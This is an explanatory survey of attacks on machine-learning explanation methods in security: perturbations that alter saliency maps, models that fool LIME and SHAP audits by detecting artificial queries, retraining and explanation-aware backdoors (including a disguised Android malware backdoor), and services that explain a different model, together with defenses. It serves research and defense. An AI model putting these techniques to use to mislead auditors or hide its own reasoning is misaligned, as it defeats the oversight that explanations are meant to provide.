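Retraining, resampling and random noise change explanations by accident, but an attacker can search for the changes that affect an explanation most. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, group attackers by what they can alter. Someone who writes a malicious PDF can alter only the input, a supplier of a trained network can alter the model, and a company answering an auditor's questions about its own product can alter the whole service that returns verdicts and explanations. Attacks that alter the input are the most studied and need the least access to the system.

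Attackers also differ in what they want to achieve:

| Aim | Verdict | Explanation | What a malware author might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | stays the same | changes | The alert still appears, but the analyst follows a false lead or dismisses it |
| Explanation-preserving | changes | stays the same | The file passes, and a reviewer sees nothing unusual |
| Dual | changes | changes | The file passes as a different kind of threat, with reasons to match |

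An attacker may aim for a particular false explanation or for any explanation that differs from the original. Noppel and Wressnegger also list common restrictions on altered inputs. The change may have to be too small to notice, work on many inputs at once, or stay within the few features the attacker controls.

### The objectives as optimization problems

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, formulated the prediction-preserving attack, which Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit as the first adversarial attack on explanations. It chooses a change δ to the input x so as to

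maximize D( r(x), r(x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) = F(x)

Here r(x) is the attribution vector and D measures how much two attributions differ, for example by the weight that the original top features lose. The first condition limits the change in any single feature to ε. The second keeps the predicted label F the same.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, aimed for a specific false explanation, rᵗ. Their attack has to

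minimize ‖ r(x + δ) − rᵗ ‖² + γ · ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖²

The first term is the distance to the false explanation, and the second is the change in the classifier's output. The weight γ sets how important it is to the attacker to keep the output unchanged. Preserving the output is stricter than preserving only the label, because an analyst who checked the score would also see almost no difference.

For the explanation-preserving attack, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, used the objective

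minimize −log f_c(x + δ) + λ · ‖ r(x + δ) − rᵗ ‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f_c is the probability of the class c that the attacker wants. The first term is small when the classifier is confident in that wrong class. The second is small when the explanation matches rᵗ, which in their main experiments was the explanation of the unaltered image, and λ balances the two.

Keeping the original explanation makes sense for images, where a map usually shows only which region mattered. If the map for a misclassified photo of a dog still highlights the dog, nothing looks wrong. For a PDF, keeping the original explanation could expose the attack, because citing JavaScript as the reason a file is harmless would look absurd. A malware author would do better to copy the explanation of a typical harmless file. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows this because rᵗ can be any explanation.

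### Why a tiny change can be enough

A classifier's score can barely move while its slope changes completely. Take a linear score with a small, rapid ripple added:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₁)

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its slope, 10 · cos(1000x₁), varies between 10 and −10. At x₁ = 0, the gradient is (11, 2), so the first feature looks like by far the strongest evidence for the verdict. At x₁ = 0.00314, the gradient is (−9, 2), and the same feature looks like the strongest evidence against it. Between these two points, the first component of the gradient changes by 20 while the score changes by only about 0.003, which an attacker could cancel by lowering x₂ by 0.0016.

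Without the ripple, the gradient would be (1, 2) at every input. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this more generally using the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives. When the input changes by a small δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ. For a linear model, H is zero, so the gradient stays the same.

They also argue that having many features makes the problem worse. In a model that applies one curved function to a weighted sum, the attacker can nudge every feature in the direction of its weight, and the nudges add up. If the weight vector has length 1 and its entries are equal in size, the effect grows with the square root of the number of features, which is about 12 for 135 features and 388 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. The ranking of features never changes in this model, because all the attributions grow or shrink by the same factor. Changing the ranking requires a network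 that combines several such functions. In the experiments, explanations were easier to disturb for large images than for small ones, which still fits the argument.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same weakness geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the score has to move along the surface. If the surface is nearly flat, the perpendicular direction hardly turns, but if it bends sharply, a short move can turn it a long way. For a gradient n(x) scaled to length 1, they prove that

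‖ n(p) − n(q) ‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

Here p and q are two nearby inputs with the same score, d is the distance between them along the surface, and λ_max is the greatest curvature in the area. C depends on the network's weights, and β describes how sharply its activation functions bend. The theorem assumes that the gradient does not come too close to zero.

The distance between two inputs along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between them. In the ripple example, the two points are 0.0035 apart in a straight line but about 0.011 apart along the curve of equal score. The bound therefore allows two almost identical files to have very different explanations. It is only an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that manipulation is possible.

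Integrated Gradients is much harder to disturb in this example. With a baseline of zeros, the first feature's attribution is x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₁), and the shift that changed the gradient by 20 changes this attribution by 0.003, because averaging the gradient along the path cancels the ripple. The protection is weaker when features interact, because completeness then fixes the total of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features.

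### Smoothing as a defense

Averaging the gradient over one full wave of the ripple, about 0.006 in x₁, removes the ripple's effect and gives (1, 2) at both points. SmoothGrad, an existing method, does something similar by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients.

Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect by changing the neurons instead. A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where the curvature is unlimited. They replace it with the softplus function,

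softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

which rounds the corner off. A smaller β gives a rounder curve and a tighter bound in the theorem. They found that a β of about 1 works well. The verdict still comes from the original network, and only the explanation uses the rounded one. This takes a single forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

Lowering β brought back the original explanations of manipulated images for all six methods tested. The defense's designers also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, as an attacker who knew about the defense would, and the results resembled the attacker's target less closely than without smoothing. This is good evidence that smoothing makes attacks harder, although it comes from the designers' own attacks on images.

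Smoothing makes an explanation less faithful to the classifier. In the ripple example, (1, 2) describes the broad trend of the score, but the slope at the first point is 11. The rounded network also differs from the one that produced the verdict. The smoothed version may suit an analyst who wants to know which contents generally push the score up, but it is unreliable for predicting the effect of a very small change.

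### The image experiments of 2017 to 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three explanation methods, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. When they randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 units, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks of the same size changed the explanations far more, without changing the classifier's labels. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, as the ripple example would suggest.

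Altered inputs can also change the results of influence functions, which explain a classifier's decision by identifying the training examples that affected it most. In a test on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after the attack. An explanation that shows an analyst similar known malware could have the same weakness.

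Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the changed explanation to the network itself, whose sensitivity differs between the original image and the altered one. The gradient correctly measures that sensitivity at both points, so calculating the gradient more accurately would not help.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can also choose the new explanation. For each of six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, they altered 100 images, using the explanation of another randomly chosen image as the target for each. For instance, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. They got comparable results on three other networks.

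Warnecke and colleagues recommended two methods to security teams, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation, and both are among the six that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated. Warnecke and colleagues assessed robustness from the image studies by Zhang and by Dombrowski, and did not attack explanations on their own four security systems. They noted that the subject was not yet well understood.

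Zhang and colleagues altered images to change the classifier's prediction while keeping its explanation similar. They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with two networks and four explanation methods. It produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of cases, about as often as an ordinary attack that ignores explanations. They measured the overlap between the original explanation map and the new one by dividing the area both maps highlight by the area at least one highlights. They counted the new map as plausible if the overlap exceeded 0.5, a threshold borrowed from object detection. The average overlap exceeded 0.5 for every explanation method.

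The table gives more detail for two of the methods on one network. MASK searches for the parts of an image whose removal lowers the score most, and RTS trains a second network to produce the map. The last two columns show how often a separate detector caught the altered images by comparing the classifier's output before and after blurring.

| Attack | Overlap, MASK | Overlap, RTS | Caught, MASK | Caught, RTS |
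|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the verdict only | 0.21 | 0.29 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| On verdict and explanation | 0.65 | 0.93 | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Also adapted to the detector | 0.61 | 0.94 | 16.5% | 3.4% |

The detector was excellent until attackers took it into account, and evading it barely reduced the quality of the false explanation. A defense tested only against attackers who do not know about it can therefore look much better than it is.

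Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to a gap between the classifier and its explanation. When an explanation captures only part of what drives a verdict, an attacker can change the rest. They also found that an input built to fool one type of explanation method often fails against another, which suggests using several types. Baniecki and Biecek describe a related defense that averages the maps from different methods. It held up better when the attacker had targeted only one of them. But an attacker who knows which methods are averaged can include them all in the attack's objective, and methods that are nearly identical mathematically add little protection.

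All these attacks assumed full access to the network. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can train a substitute by querying the original, but they left attacks that use a substitute to later work.

### Features that cannot change slightly

The PDF classifier's features are all 0 or 1. If ε is less than 1, the only input within the limit is the file itself, so the attacks above cannot alter it. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest making inputs discrete as a defense, and many security classifiers already use discrete inputs.

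Discrete features block the attack but don't fix the explanation. Suppose x₁ in the ripple example can only be 0 or 1. The attacker can no longer shift it by 0.003, but the gradient at 0 is still 11. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the score by only 1.008, so the gradient is about 11 times the feature's actual effect even without an attacker. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would both give 1.008 for a file that has the feature.

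An attacker can also make larger changes to a PDF than to an image, where the changes have to be invisible. Few people would notice an extra font or a dot in the PDF's author field. In the toy detector, one such dot can remove JavaScript from an occlusion explanation while the score stays at its maximum. If a malware author can add any combination of 20 harmless features, they can make about a million versions of the file, and they need only one whose explanation is useful to them.

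The main restriction is that the file must still work. A malicious PDF that relies on JavaScript must keep it, and an altered program must still run. Attackers can usually add content more easily than they can remove it. Network records have further constraints. For example, the number of packets limits the number of bytes. The image results therefore show that explanations can fail to match verdicts, but the success rates of 96% to 100% are weak evidence of how often a malware author would succeed.

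### Phishing and traffic classifiers in 2026

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026) is closer to security practice. It reports attacks on classifiers for phishing websites and three kinds of network traffic, and measures how much the SHAP attributions changed. The attacks were designed to change only the verdict, so any change in the explanation was a side effect. They could move each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

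The study attacks the tree-based classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, with three methods that only query the model. ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes in the input, Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, and HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels. Rajhans and Khawarev measured the stability of explanations only under ZOO and Square Attack. For those two, the table gives accuracy averaged over all attack sizes, followed by the study's stability index.

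| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ZOO | Accuracy, Square | Stability, ZOO | Stability, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 | 0.230 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
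| NF-ToN-IoT | random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 | about 0.105 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.176 |

The ZOO attack barely lowered XGBoost's accuracy on phishing sites because a tree model's score is constant between its thresholds, so small input changes usually give the attack no slope to follow. The attributions still shifted, and Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead an analyst.

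The stability index is weaker support for this than it seems. It is defined as

index = 1 − average over attack sizes ε of ( drift at ε / drift at the largest ε )

If drift grows steadily from zero, the index is 0.5, however much the attributions change overall. A value near 0 means the drift is already close to its maximum under the smallest attacks. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index is relative and advise reading it alongside the absolute drift.

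The absolute drift is also hard to compare, because XGBoost's attributions are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. On HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack, XGBoost's moved by 0.063 to 0.101 per feature and the forest's by 0.008 to 0.010. A change in log-odds changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so the real difference is probably much smaller than tenfold. The ranking of the two classifiers also reverses on HIKARI-2021 when Square Attack replaces ZOO. With ZOO, the forest had the higher index for all five random seeds on UNSW-NB15, but for only three of the five on NF-ToN-IoT.

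Some of the drift in the explanations may be correct. A tree model's attributions can change only when a feature crosses a threshold, and that often changes the score too. A drop in score from 0.99 to 0.70 doesn't affect accuracy, but a faithful explanation has to reflect it. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by holding the whole output nearly constant.

The study also included a small neural network, and the attacker had access to its gradients. The network's attributions drifted most for the features with the largest gradients, and the drift grew with the size of the attack. These attributions came from Kernel SHAP with 200 samples per explanation, so sampling noise may account for part of the drift.

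None of the attacks had to produce a valid website or connection. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as having two or three possible values, but the attacks changed them by fractions. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did repair their altered traffic to obey protocol rules, and they also found that explanations changed substantially. However, their attack was also designed to evade the detector. The two studies show that explanations of traffic classifiers are fragile under attack, but neither measures how well an attacker could choose a false explanation for working traffic.

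### Using explanations to expose attacks

Some researchers hope to use this sensitivity to detect attacks. If an ordinary attack on the classifier's verdict also disturbs the explanation, an unusual explanation could reveal the attack. Bhusal and colleagues tested this idea on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects). They altered images with a standard attack, computed gradient attributions, and measured how widely the values were spread. They classified an image as altered if the spread fell on one side of a threshold.

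| Dataset | Measure of spread | Sign of an altered image | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | coefficient of interquartile range | below 0.925 | 99.38% | 93.64% |
| MNIST | median absolute deviation | above 0.011 | 82.89% | 82.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | coefficient of interquartile range | below 0.5 | 90.12% | 82.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | median absolute deviation | below 0.75 | 99.63% | 93.50% |

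Precision is the share of flagged images that were altered, and recall is the share of altered images that the test flagged. The best results are impressive, but altered images had a higher median absolute deviation than clean ones on MNIST and a lower one on CIFAR-10. The researchers set the thresholds after looking at each dataset, so a defender could not simply reuse them elsewhere. With Integrated Gradients, the deviation no longer separated altered images from clean ones. Bhusal and colleagues add that the approach does not suit large images such as ImageNet's and misses the Carlini-Wagner attack, another well-known way of altering inputs.

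The precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half the MNIST test images were altered, the figures imply that the test wrongly flagged about 0.6% of clean images. If only one image in a thousand were altered, about 14% of the test's alarms would be correct.

One of the two experts whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed warned that an attacker could adapt to the test by controlling the spread of the attributions. Bhusal and colleagues did not try this. Zhang and colleagues had already built attacks that keep an explanation close to the original, which is harder than matching its spread. However, these attacks had the smallest advantage over an ordinary attack on gradient explanations, which this test uses, so the test might be somewhat harder to evade than tests that use other explanations. A security team could use an unusual explanation as a reason to inspect a file, but a normal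 one is no evidence that the file is safe.

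## Models and explanation services built to mislead

A supplier who wants to hide how a classifier works can manipulate its explanations much more easily than an attacker who can only alter files, because the supplier controls the classifier that the auditor examines. LIME and SHAP base their explanations on the classifier's outputs for artificial inputs, and many white-box methods use its gradients. Accuracy tests don't check those outputs or gradients, because they measure only whether the classifier labels real inputs correctly. The supplier can therefore change the explanations and still deliver a classifier that performs as promised.

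### One answer for real inputs, another for artificial ones

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that these two methods query a classifier with inputs that rarely occur in practice. The supplier has a classifier f that would not survive an audit and an innocent-looking one, ψ, and delivers a combination of the two:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

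Another classifier picks the branch. The supplier trains it on real records and on altered copies like those LIME or SHAP would generate.

Suppose a PDF detector simply flags every file with a dot in its author field, so f(x) = x₁, where x₁ is `author_dot`. To hide this, the supplier adds a branch that looks only for JavaScript, ψ(x) = x₂, where x₂ is `count_js`. The error that LIME minimizes when it fits its surrogate g now has two parts:

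Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² over real-looking copies + Σ π(z) · ( ψ(z) − g(z) )² over artificial copies

If the branch classifier recognizes every copy, the first sum is empty and LIME fits its surrogate to ψ alone. The result is g(x) = x₂, with a weight of 1 for JavaScript and 0 for the dot. The fit is perfect, so measuring the surrogate's error on the copies, as the original LIME paper recommends, would falsely reassure the auditor. A deletion test could also give false reassurance. If a flagged file has both features, deleting the JavaScript produces an artificial input that ψ scores 0, while deleting the dot leaves the score at 1. Looking for flagged files without JavaScript would be a better test, because the surrogate predicts 0 for them while the detector returns 1.

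The branch classifier only has to recognize more than half of the copies to flip LIME's ranking of the two features, as long as its mistakes are independent of those features. If it recognizes a share q of the copies, the average score of a copy is (1 − q)x₁ + qx₂, so LIME gives the dot a weight of 1 − q and JavaScript a weight of q.

SHAP explanations are harder to manipulate completely because the attributions must add up to the real score. Suppose a flagged file has 20 features, including a dot, and no JavaScript. The file scores 1, and every altered copy goes to ψ and scores 0. Only the complete set of features scores 1, so the Shapley values split that score equally, 0.05 each. The dot still appears in the explanation, but it looks no more important than the other 19 features.

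Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets about people: COMPAS (whether defendants reoffend), Communities and Crime, and German Credit. The classifier they wanted to hide relied on race or gender, and without the second branch, LIME and SHAP both ranked that feature first. Adding the branch left decisions on real data almost unchanged, but the explanations now attributed them to unrelated features. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. They also varied the branch classifier's F1 score. LIME withstood the attack until the score reached about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 and got worse gradually.

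None of these datasets comes from security, but the attack might well be easier there because altered traffic records that break protocol rules are easy to recognize.

The natural defense is to query the model only with realistic inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that a second branch that acts only on rule-breaking inputs cannot affect an explanation method that never queries them. However, an altered copy of an input can obey every rule and still look unusual, so the supplier could train a finer classifier to choose the branch. Noppel's dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (defended April 2026), lists POMELO, a version of LIME that generates complete new inputs instead of switching features off. These inputs are measurably closer to real data. The same work found that descriptive accuracy, the deletion score, depends closely on how an explanation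 method alters its inputs, which is another reason not to rely on that score alone.

Another defense is to detect the second branch itself. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* uses a nearest-neighbor method to find answers that are abnormal for their inputs. In the PDF example, an auditor might notice that the detector flags real files with a dot but clears very similar artificial ones. The method needs a trustworthy collection of real inputs for comparison.

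SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, its explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the branch classifier's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined more slowly than LIME's. But Chauhan and colleagues tested it only against branch classifiers built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a fair comparison would need one built to fool the combination. They also didn't measure how good the explanations are without an attack. Multiplying the values can also distort the results. A feature that both methods score at −0.3, as evidence against the verdict, gets +0.09, as if it supported the verdict. And if an attacker gets either method to give a feature exactly zero, the product is zero too.

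### Retraining that changes the explanation but not the accuracy

White-box methods don't send LIME's artificial queries, so the two-branch model isn't aimed at them. But accuracy on real inputs doesn't determine a network's slopes either. Suppose every real PDF has either both JavaScript markers or neither, and a detector computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose two markers always appear together in real files, and a detector computes its score as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the corresponding marker is present and 0 if it is absent. If the weights sum to 1, the detector scores 1 when both markers are present and 0 when neither is. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), which can be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (2, −1), so a supplier can choose the explanation that looks best without changing the verdict on any real file.

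Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, used this freedom in large image networks. They retrained finished networks to minimize

classification error + λ · explanation penalty

where λ sets how much the false explanation matters compared with accuracy. One version of the penalty measures the distance between the network's explanation and a pattern that the supplier has chosen, such as the edge of the picture. Another takes relevance away from the pixels that originally had the most. A third moves the center of the highlighted area, and a fourth swaps the explanations of two classes, so that the explanation for "elephant" highlights a fire engine.

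The table shows how often retraining produced the intended change in relevance propagation, which Heo and colleagues measured at a late layer of each network. They used 10,000 ImageNet images for the first three rows and 200 composite pictures for the last row, which gives the figures for "elephant".

| Intended change | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight a fixed region | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
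| Suppress the original top pixels | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Move the center | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Swap two classes | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all the retrained networks, including those meant to fool another explanation method. The success rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, so the differences between rows are less meaningful than they appear. Still, the retrained networks led to false explanations even for images that were not in their training data. An attacker who alters one image at a time cannot achieve this.

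Heo and colleagues also give an example closer to an audit. They trained a network to predict income, and relevance propagation gave race and sex high importance. After they retrained the network with a penalty on the relevance of those two features, its accuracy was essentially the same, but the explanation no longer showed the bias.

Heo and colleagues used a deletion test on one DenseNet121 network to check whether retraining had changed what the network uses, which would make the new explanation correct. Deleting pixels in the order given by the original explanation hurt the retrained network about as much as the original network. Deleting them in the order given by the new explanation hurt the retrained network less than deleting them at random. At least in this case, the network still relied on what it had used before retraining. An auditor without access to the original network could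 compare deletion in the explanation's order with random deletion, and a result worse than random would be a strong warning.

Adding noise to the network's parameters did not undo the manipulation. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and Heo and colleagues got a convincing false explanation from it only by sacrificing about 10% of top-5 accuracy. Security teams could also compare explanation methods, because a network retrained to mislead one method only sometimes misled others. Retraining to mislead Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using a late layer's activations, often left relevance propagation nearly unaffected.

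Another defense, described by Noppel and Wressnegger, projects an explanation onto the directions in which real inputs vary, which removes the part that cannot be tested against the data. In the example with two markers, real files differ only along the direction (1, 1). Projecting (w₁, w₂) onto it gives ((w₁ + w₂)/2, (w₁ + w₂)/2), which is (0.5, 0.5) whatever weights the supplier chooses. Estimating these directions is much harder for 135 on-off features than for two, and the auditor has to get the data from somewhere other than the supplier.

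### Backdoors that forge the explanation as well

A retrained network of this kind always gives false explanations, so an auditor has many chances to notice them. With a backdoor, the attacker controls when they appear. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes a network return a chosen verdict whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Explanations of ordinary backdoors tend to highlight the trigger, so some defenses use explanations to find it.

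Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, trained three versions of backdoored networks in which the trigger also controls the explanation. In the first, the verdict stays correct but the explanation shows a pattern the attacker chose. In the second, called a red herring, the verdict changes and the explanation highlights something irrelevant. In the third, called full disguise, the verdict changes but the explanation stays as it would have been without the trigger.

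The main tests used CIFAR-10 images, a small patch as the trigger, and three explanation methods: gradients, Grad-CAM and a form of relevance propagation. Noppel and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images, how often the trigger produced the chosen verdict, and how far the explanation was from its target. Clean accuracy stayed between 90.9% and 92.1%, compared with 91.9% for the original network. In the second and third versions, the trigger produced the chosen verdict at least 99.4% of the time. Plain gradients were the hardest to forge because they consist of scattered points, which makes it difficult to highlight a large area.

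Full disguise defeated two defenses that rely on Grad-CAM. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region and pastes it onto other images to see whether it changes their classifications. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements separated images with and without an ordinary trigger almost perfectly, but scored at most 65% with the disguised backdoor, against 50% for guessing. Februus erases the highlighted region and fills it in. This repair reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3% but left the disguised one's above 99%.

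For their security test, Noppel and colleagues attacked an Android malware classifier. They used 129,728 apps, training and tuning a small network on those from 2014 and testing it on those from 2015 and 2016. They chose the red herring version because keeping the original explanation would reveal the attack. The trigger was content that does not affect how an app works, and the false explanation listed the ten features most common in harmless apps. The network classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless, and the ten features in its explanations matched the attacker's list almost perfectly, with an average overlap of 0.999.

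A buyer would have had little evidence of the manipulation. On apps without the trigger, the F1 score fell only from 0.679 to 0.672. Precision fell from 0.659 to 0.574, which raised the share of false alerts from 34% to 43%, but only someone with the original network could have made that comparison. The top ten features for these apps had an overlap of 0.883 with the original explanations. Warnecke and colleagues found a larger change between an Android classifier and its imitations. The two studies used different explanation methods, but a change of this size would probably pass for the effect of an ordinary update. The false list of features is also plausible, because it includes the launcher category and the internet permission, which both appeared in Warnecke and colleagues' explanation of a harmless app.

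Comparing several explanation methods can expose a network trained to fool one of them, but may miss a network trained to fool them all. A network trained to forge gradients had an average error of 0.12 from the target explanation on gradients and more than 1.5 on the other two methods. When Noppel and colleagues trained one network against all three, the error was at most 0.05 on each. They argue that an attacker can't know which methods the analyst will use and that covering all of them would probably take too much computation. Keeping the choice secret therefore protects the analyst, but less so if the analyst uses the standard tool for the job, which an attacker could guess.

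Adding noise to the inputs was a poor defense because it ruined the accuracy on clean images long before it disabled the trigger. SmoothGrad weakened the attack slightly, until the researchers included it in the training. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the work, offers a more promising clue, reporting that these backdoors change a network's parameters considerably more than ordinary ones do. Noppel and Wressnegger also expect that fine-pruning, which alternately removes neurons and retrains on clean data, would remove such backdoors, but in 2024 they knew of no thorough study of how to detect manipulated explanations in a model.

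### Explanations of a different model

A company that offers its classifier only as an online service can mislead users without altering the classifier, by returning the real verdict with an explanation of a different model. Noppel and Wressnegger describe an attack of this kind by Aïvodji and colleagues (2019). The company trains a set of fairer surrogate models in advance. For each query, it picks the surrogate whose prediction is closest to the real verdict and explains that one. The original classifier still gives all the verdicts, so the attack can't be detected by testing accuracy.

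Inspecting the surrogate and checking that it agrees with the service would not help an auditor much. The company selected the surrogate for that agreement, and a surrogate can agree closely with a classifier while relying on different features.

The auditor needs to compute the explanation independently, or at least test what the supplied one implies. If the supplied explanation attributes a verdict to a file's JavaScript, the auditor can remove the JavaScript and resubmit the file. An unchanged score would be suspicious but not proof of deception, because the file may contain a second sufficient reason for the verdict. If the auditor runs LIME on the service, the company's substitute explanation no longer matters, but a two-branch model would still mislead the auditor. Noppel and Wressnegger say it is an open problem how public authorities could verify the inner workings of such a system.

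### What access the attacks need

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-branch model | The delivered model | How the auditor's method alters inputs |
| Retrained network | The network's training | Which explanation method the auditor uses |
| Explanation-aware backdoor | The network's training, and later the input | Which explanation method the analyst uses |
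| Substituted explanation | The whole service | That the auditor will accept the service's explanations |

More people can control a model's training than one might expect. Noppel and colleagues point out that many organizations hand training over to outside platforms, and that an intruder could replace a model after it has been installed. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger still described it as an open question whether an attacker could forge explanations by tampering only with the training data. Noppel's dissertation cites later work that did this against LIME and SHAP, on images and tables. It also presents a composite attack on image classifiers. Poisoned training data first plants an ordinary backdoor, and a small change to each input later hides the trigger from the explanation. A malware classifier that learns from files submitted by strangers could be exposed to the first step even if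 its supplier is honest.

All of this evidence comes from experiments, and none of these works documents a supplier, a service or an intruder using such an attack in practice. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful one would produce normal verdicts and believable explanations.

### Why "robust" means different things

Researchers who propose a defense usually say that it makes explanations robust, but they don't all mean the same thing. Noppel and Wressnegger put the different meanings into one form. Each is a rule about pairs of inputs x and x′:

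if x and x′ meet a restriction, then r(x) and r(x′) must meet a constraint

Leaving aside differences in overall scale, the constraint can take three forms: the two explanations must be identical, lie within a fixed distance ε of each other, or differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs (a Lipschitz condition). Each form can apply to all pairs of inputs, only to pairs within a distance δ of each other, only to pairs with the same verdict, or only to pairs that meet both conditions. Combining the three forms with these four scopes gives twelve notions of robustness.

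Some of these notions imply others. If the Lipschitz condition holds with K = 5, two inputs at most 0.1 apart have explanations at most 0.5 apart, so the fixed-distance rule holds with ε = 0.5. The reverse is not true, because two inputs 0.001 apart may have explanations 0.1 apart, which satisfies ε = 0.1 but requires K to be at least 100. Three of the twelve notions are too strict to be useful, including one that would allow only a single explanation for all malicious files.

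Researchers use the term "attributional robustness" in different ways. Noppel and Wressnegger found that one group uses it for the Lipschitz condition, while two others use it to mean that nearby inputs in the same class get similar explanations. Under the second meaning, an explanation may change completely as soon as the verdict does. Fan and colleagues use "robustness" for the similarity of explanations within a malware family. Many robustness guarantees also hold only around one particular input, so they do not carry over from one file to the next.

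These definitions fit security data awkwardly. Some of the implications assume that inputs can vary continuously, but on-off features can't. If δ is below 1, a PDF in the 135-feature classifier has no neighbors, so every explanation method that gives repeatable results would count as robust, however bad its explanations are.

A defender also can't satisfy all the notions at once, because attackers want opposite things. Requiring similar explanations for nearby inputs in the same class stops attacks that change the explanation and keep the verdict. It doesn't stop attacks that change both. The defender can extend the rule to all nearby inputs, but that helps an attacker who wants to change the verdict and keep the old explanation. Requiring the explanation to change visibly whenever the verdict does would stop that attacker, but would help one who wants any different explanation. These last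 two rules conflict because the explanations for two nearby inputs on either side of the decision threshold can't differ by both at most ε and more than ε.

How much this conflict matters depends on the task. An unchanged explanation hides an attack on an image classifier but tends to expose one on a malware classifier. A malware team could therefore reasonably choose the rule for all nearby inputs, though it would be a poor choice for images.

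In a few cases, an explanation's stability can be guaranteed. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each region where the same neurons are active, so one can calculate a distance around an input within which the explanation will not change. Averaging over random noise can guarantee, with high probability, that a certain number of top features stay the same. Noppel's dissertation adds explanation-aware adversarial training, which extends three established techniques for hardening networks, and compares them with earlier ways of stabilizing explanations. This defends against altered inputs but not against a dishonest supplier, who controls the training. All twelve notions compare explanations only with one another, not with the classifier, so a service could satisfy any of the useful ones while explaining a different model.

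## Using explanations to find errors in the classifier

The best argument for using imperfect explanations is probably that they can help developers find defects in their own classifiers. Developers can test an explanation more easily than analysts or outside auditors can, because they have the training data and can query or retrain the model as often as they like. So even an explanation that may be wrong is useful to them as a hypothesis to test. Testing a wrong explanation wastes some time, but a right one can expose a defect that accuracy tests miss, since the test files usually come from the same collection as the training files and share its quirks.

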